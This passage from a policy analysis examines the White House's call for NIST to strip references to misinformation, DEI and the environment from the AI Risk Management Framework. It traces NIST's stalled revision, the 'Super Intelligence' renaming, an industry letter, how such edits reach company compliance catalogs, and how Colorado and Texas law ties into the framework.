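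The deletions matter more for some subjects than for others. Version 1.0 contains nothing on misinformation, so there is nothing to delete. The 2020 Act gives work on bias some protection, and discrimination laws also give companies a reason to test for it. The main reason to doubt that protection is that NIST dropped work on bias from the consortium agreement. The environment has the least protection because the Act does not cover it.

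### Neutrality

Brookings also accuses Trump of going from complaining about censorship to demanding it. Lawfare similarly argues that, in federal contracting, the White House cares about ideological bias "on paper" but has shown little concern about the bias in current models.

Supporters of the deletions could reply that leaving a subject out does not express a view on it. If NIST removed GOVERN 3.1, it would not be advising anyone to hire less diverse teams. This is a reasonable answer, but it does not explain the choice of subjects. The White House picked three that its opponents tend to emphasize, rather than applying a neutral rule such as removing every value judgment that lacks evidence. The administration is also willing to promote its own values, calling for open models "founded on American values" in the next section of the AI Action Plan.

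The contradiction is clearest for misinformation. The "woke AI" order requires agencies to buy truthful models, so someone must judge whether a model's answers are true. In the item on Chinese models, the White House tells CAISI to look for Communist Party talking points and censorship. Officials could defend this by distinguishing between checking a product's accuracy and policing what citizens say. That distinction is sensible, but it is not in the instruction, which tells NIST to eliminate references to misinformation of any kind.

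In August 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna described the White House's original instruction to CAISI as a way to prevent "disinformation and misinformation", and cited the Generative AI Profile in a footnote. He asked for an answer by September 1 on whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for either.

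If the reports are right, the administration has let lapse the only item in that section of the plan that required the government to check specific models for political slant. That weakens its claim that the section was about truth and free expression. But Khanna relies on press accounts and does not mention the AI RMF or the three deletions. His letter also suggests other explanations. CAISI had lost two leaders since April, one after four days in the job, and he cites reports that it had been blocked from publishing its assessments of models. The letter is evidence of trouble at CAISI, but it does not show that deleting a word from NIST's guidance caused the agency to stop testing for what the word describes.

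## What NIST has done and whom a revision would affect

As of early December 2026, more than 16 months after the AI Action Plan came out, NIST has not published a revised AI RMF, so version 1.0 is still current. NIST also does not appear to have asked the public about the three deletions.

### The rules for updating the framework

At the front of version 1.0, NIST calls the AI RMF a "living document" whose version number will show the scale of each revision. The first number stands for the generation of the framework and its companion documents, and changes only with a major revision. The second number tracks minor revisions, so small changes to the present framework would produce version 1.1. If NIST instead issued version 2.0, users could expect it to rework the Playbook and the Generative AI Profile as well.

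NIST does not define "major". Cutting the DEI phrase from the title of GOVERN 3 would surely be minor. Removing all of GOVERN 3, or section 3.7 on fairness, would be harder to call minor, because companies would lose advice. But NIST decides, and it would have some reason to label even a large edit version 1.1, since a new generation would mean more documents to revise.

NIST also promised to record every change in a Version Control Table, with the version number, the date and a description. The table's usefulness depends on how specific the descriptions are. Readers would know what had changed from an entry such as "removed 'diversity, equity, inclusion' from GOVERN 3", but if the entry were "aligned with the AI Action Plan", they would have to compare the two editions line by line.

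The rules are weakest on public comment. NIST expects to review the framework "with formal input from the AI community" no later than 2028, but it does not promise to seek such input for a minor revision. Under its own rules, it could make the deletions now as version 1.1 and still hold the review in 2028. Anyone who wants a say before then has a better argument under the 2020 Act, which requires collaboration.

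### The revision so far

NIST has said very little about the revision. At the top of the framework's online edition, NIST says that "a revised version is in progress" and that the pages below may change as new versions become available, so a company that relies on a link to them should probably save the PDF. The same notice appears above NIST's roadmap for future work on the framework, and a shorter one is on its main page about the AI RMF: "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised." All three notices were online by August 2026. NIST doesn't give a date or explain how it is choosing what to edit in any of them.

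Officials have said little more in public. On January 9, 2026, Martin Stanley, a principal researcher at NIST, gave an interview for GovCIO Media's *NIST Explains What's Next for Federal AI Standards*. The outlet's introduction cites the White House's call for a revision, but the topics it lists are security controls and agencies' trouble putting risk frameworks into practice. Kratsios defended the deletions in Congress on January 14. In February, Axios' *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework* reported that lobbyists expected a revised version soon.

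That was ten months ago. The delay is odd if NIST plans only to delete two phrases, since it wrote all of version 1.0 in 18 months. NIST may be planning a broader revision, officials may disagree about how far to go, or nobody there may consider the work urgent.

NIST keeps a list of past comment rounds on a page called *AI RMF Development*, and as of June 2026 they all belonged to version 1.0. Over the same period, the agency sought comments on several other documents about AI:

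- On December 16, 2025, it released a preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, and took comments until January 30.
- On August 7, 2026, it opened a 60-day comment period on a method for testing AI systems, in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).
- On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft catalog of attacks on machine learning systems and the defenses against them, with comments open until December 18.
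- On November 24, its center for testing AI models asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability an AI system gives people, for instance to carry out a cyberattack.

NIST still routinely consults the public on AI guidance, and it could have done so on a draft of the deletions at any point since July 2025.

The long wait has also led to some false reports. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a post on a site about risk templates, has a headline offering to explain what is changing, but the text says that "a formal version '1.1' hasn't dropped as a single published document". *NIST AI RMF*, a guide for software developers, describes the four functions of "Framework 1.1" as if that edition existed. Other vendors write about a draft 2.0 from April 2026. No NIST document supports either claim. NIST did release a concept note for a new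 profile that April, which may be the source of the confusion.

### What NIST published in the meantime

A profile applies the framework to a particular technology or industry. The concept note, dated April 7, 2026, is for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water services. NIST says the profile will point operators to "specific risk management practices to consider" when they use AI. Its announcement does not mention fairness, bias, misinformation or environmental impact. NIST decided to base a new profile on the AI RMF nine months after the White House told it to revise the framework, which suggests that it expects the basic structure to remain.

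The August draft is more closely tied to the framework, which NIST says "specifically calls for" a methodology for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The draft gives organizations a four-stage method for designing their own assessment. They put a system through "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to whatever they want to measure. A hospital might have doctors use its sepsis program on old patient records (an event), log each alert (a tool) and collect the results on missed cases (a block).

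Neither the announcement nor the abstract includes the words "fairness", "bias", "misinformation" or "environment". NIST mentions "minimizing negative impacts" but leaves each organization to decide which impacts to measure. The hospital could compare missed cases by age group, as MEASURE 2.11 recommends, or measure only speed. A general testing method doesn't need a list of harms, so the omission doesn't mean much. But the method can't replace MEASURE 2.11 or MEASURE 2.12, because it helps companies that have already decided to check for bias or energy use, while those subcategories prompt companies to check in the first place.

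Most of NIST's other recent AI work is about security. American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* reported that NIST designed the Cyber AI Profile to complement the AI RMF, "which covers broader risks such as bias and fairness". In November 2026, NIST published *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people about what to do when AI systems fail or are attacked. NIST gives the AI Action Plan as the motivation, so it has acted on other parts of the plan while the revision remains pending. The report covers harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, which is broad enough to include a discriminatory system, but the follow-up work NIST lists, such as an update to its cybersecurity incident guidelines, is mostly technical.

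These publications are decent evidence of what NIST now works on, but they are little help in predicting how it will edit the AI RMF, because a manual on cyberattacks would contain little about workforce diversity under any president. The consortium agreement of March 2025 is still a better guide to the revision.

#### The switch to "super intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which directed agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence". By the next day, NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which runs the AI RMF, had an "SI Program" instead of an AI program and had posted a notice that it was updating its communications "as directed".

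NIST has not finished changing "AI" to "SI". One of the program's five areas of work is still called "Using AI to Enhance Productivity", although the sentence below that heading describes NIST as using SI. The email address for questions about the framework still belongs to the "NIST AI RMF Team". The menu on NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework". The agency renamed that page but kept its original date.

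The switch shows that NIST can carry out a White House instruction about wording within a day when the instruction is clear and needs no interpretation. The order on terminology specified which word to use, unlike the item in the AI Action Plan. The switch also involved a web page, which is much easier to change than a publication that companies cite by number.

The new term could also make the revision look much bigger than it is. If NIST applies it to the framework, the title and nearly every page will change. Software that compares the two editions would then show the three deletions among hundreds of substitutions.

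### The trade associations' letter

On February 12, 2026, ten trade associations wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the revision. According to BSA's *Industry Groups* (2026), the signers were:

- the Alliance for Automotive Innovation
- the Alliance for Digital Innovation
- the American Bankers Association
- the Business Software Alliance (BSA)
- the Consumer Technology Association
- CTIA, which represents the wireless industry
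- the Information Technology Industry Council
- NCTA, which represents cable and internet companies
- the Software & Information Industry Association
- TechNet

The associations asked Lutnick to "preserve the framework's core structure and functions" as his department prepared "targeted modifications". ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) quotes a passage in which they credited the framework with giving everyone a "common language" and enough flexibility to work in different states and countries. They also reminded Lutnick that companies had "invested heavily" in putting it into practice.

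The published excerpts of the letter do not defend DEI, work on misinformation or environmental reporting. In a line Axios quotes, the groups presented the framework as "the ideal vehicle" for the administration's own priorities. This was probably good tactics, since a trade association that wants something from the Commerce Department has little to gain from arguing about diversity. But it also means the letter is not evidence that the industry opposes the three deletions. NIST could delete the DEI phrase from GOVERN 3, or reword the category to ask for mixed expertise, and still give the associations everything they requested. It is less clear whether NIST could do so if it removed the whole category.

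Lobbyists were blunter with Axios than the associations were with Lutnick. They feared that officials would cut parts of the framework the administration considered "woke" or associated with Biden, after businesses had spent time and money on them. They said that updating federal guidance is normal, but that a broad rewrite could upend companies' compliance work and prompt states to issue their own risk guidelines. Axios does not name these lobbyists, and their clients have an obvious interest in a voluntary federal guide that keeps states from writing stricter ones. Still, the worry about cost is credible, given how companies use the framework.

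### How an edit reaches a company

Most large companies keep a catalog of controls, which are internal rules that someone can check, and record which outside standards each control helps to satisfy. Few work directly from NIST's text. The hospital group from the earlier examples might have a control that requires a nurse, a statistician and a lawyer on the committee that reviews clinical AI. Compliance staff would write "GOVERN 3.1" next to that control.

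Many companies get these links from published tables. One of them, Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (March 27, 2026), matches each item in AI RMF 1.0 to controls in its publisher's own catalog. For example, GOVERN 1 is a "subset of" control AAT-01, with a score of 10, and "intersects with" control GOV-02, with a score of 8. NIST also publishes tables, which it calls crosswalks, linking the AI RMF to other standards.

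Suppose NIST published a version 1.1 without GOVERN 3.1. The change would reach the hospital in roughly this order:

1. Organizations that maintain tables would compare the two editions and delete the row for GOVERN 3.1.
2. Companies that sell compliance software would load the new table into their products.
3. The hospital's software would show that its rule about the committee no longer had a source in the AI RMF.
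4. Compliance staff would decide whether to keep the rule, and an auditor would later check the hospital against whatever they had decided.

The hospital might keep the rule because another standard in its catalog has a similar provision, or because the committee works well. It is more likely to drop the rule if GOVERN 3.1 was the only source and someone wants to cut meetings.

The effects would also depend on the type of edit. Deleting a subcategory would create little work, but its advice would be lost. If NIST instead moved a subcategory, such as GOVERN 3.2 on human oversight, to GOVERN 2, the advice would survive in full, but it would need a new number, probably GOVERN 2.4, and everyone with a table that uses the old number would have to correct it. Rewording a subcategory under the same number would create the least work for companies, but the change would be the easiest to miss, since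 old links would still work and staff might never reread the text. Each new edition would also change the obligations of a supplier whose contract requires it to follow the current version, while a supplier that has agreed to follow "AI RMF 1.0" would remain bound to the 2023 text.

### State laws

A state can give voluntary federal guidance legal consequences by offering companies that follow it a defense in court. Colorado planned to do this with the AI RMF. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against discrimination, and companies that followed the latest version of the framework would have had a defense if the state's attorney general sued them. NIST could therefore have changed what companies had to do to qualify for that defense by publishing a new version, without a vote by Colorado's legislature.

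That act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, about six weeks before the old law's start date (Morrison Foerster, 2026). According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, legislators eliminated the duty of care and the impact assessments that companies would have needed for the earlier "safe harbor". GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, lists the protection for following the AI RMF among the provisions removed.

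The new law is mainly about transparency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes requirements for companies whose automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. The requirements apply from January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays them. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists "None" under governance requirements, though the firm suggests that companies consider keeping an inventory of their AI systems to help them notify consumers. GOVERN 1.6 recommends such an inventory, so that part of the framework would still be useful in Colorado, even though the law no longer rewards companies for following it.

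Texas is now the more important case. Its AI law, House Bill 149, took effect on January 1, 2026, and overrides any city or county rules on the use of AI (Texas Legislature, 2025). The law includes a defense based on NIST's Generative AI Profile, not on AI RMF 1.0. According to Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature*, a company is not liable if it finds a violation through, for example, its own testing or feedback from developers, or if it "substantially complied" with the profile or another recognized framework for managing AI risk.

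The White House's footnote cites only AI RMF 1.0. If NIST makes the three deletions only there and publishes a version 1.1, the profile and the main route to the Texas defense stay the same. If NIST edits the profile too, the defense changes with it, because the statute refers to the profile's most recent version. For example, if NIST dropped its advice to check output for "potential misinformation", a company that had never done such checks would find it easier to claim substantial compliance, but only slightly, since one suggested action among so many would rarely decide a case. Even if NIST withdrew the profile, a defendant could use another recognized framework, such as the international standard ISO 42001.

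Congress could affect Texas companies much more than NIST could. When the governor signed the bill in 2025, federal legislators were considering a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and the governor's office noted in the signing message that nobody yet knew what form federal law would take. Congress left the moratorium out of that year's budget law. A similar measure would remove the liability, so companies would no longer need the defense.

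The change of terminology raises a smaller problem for Texas. Legislators identified the profile by its full title, which begins "Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework". If NIST reissued the profile with "Super Intelligence" in the title, a company would have to argue in court that the new version was the latest edition of the same document, though it would probably succeed.
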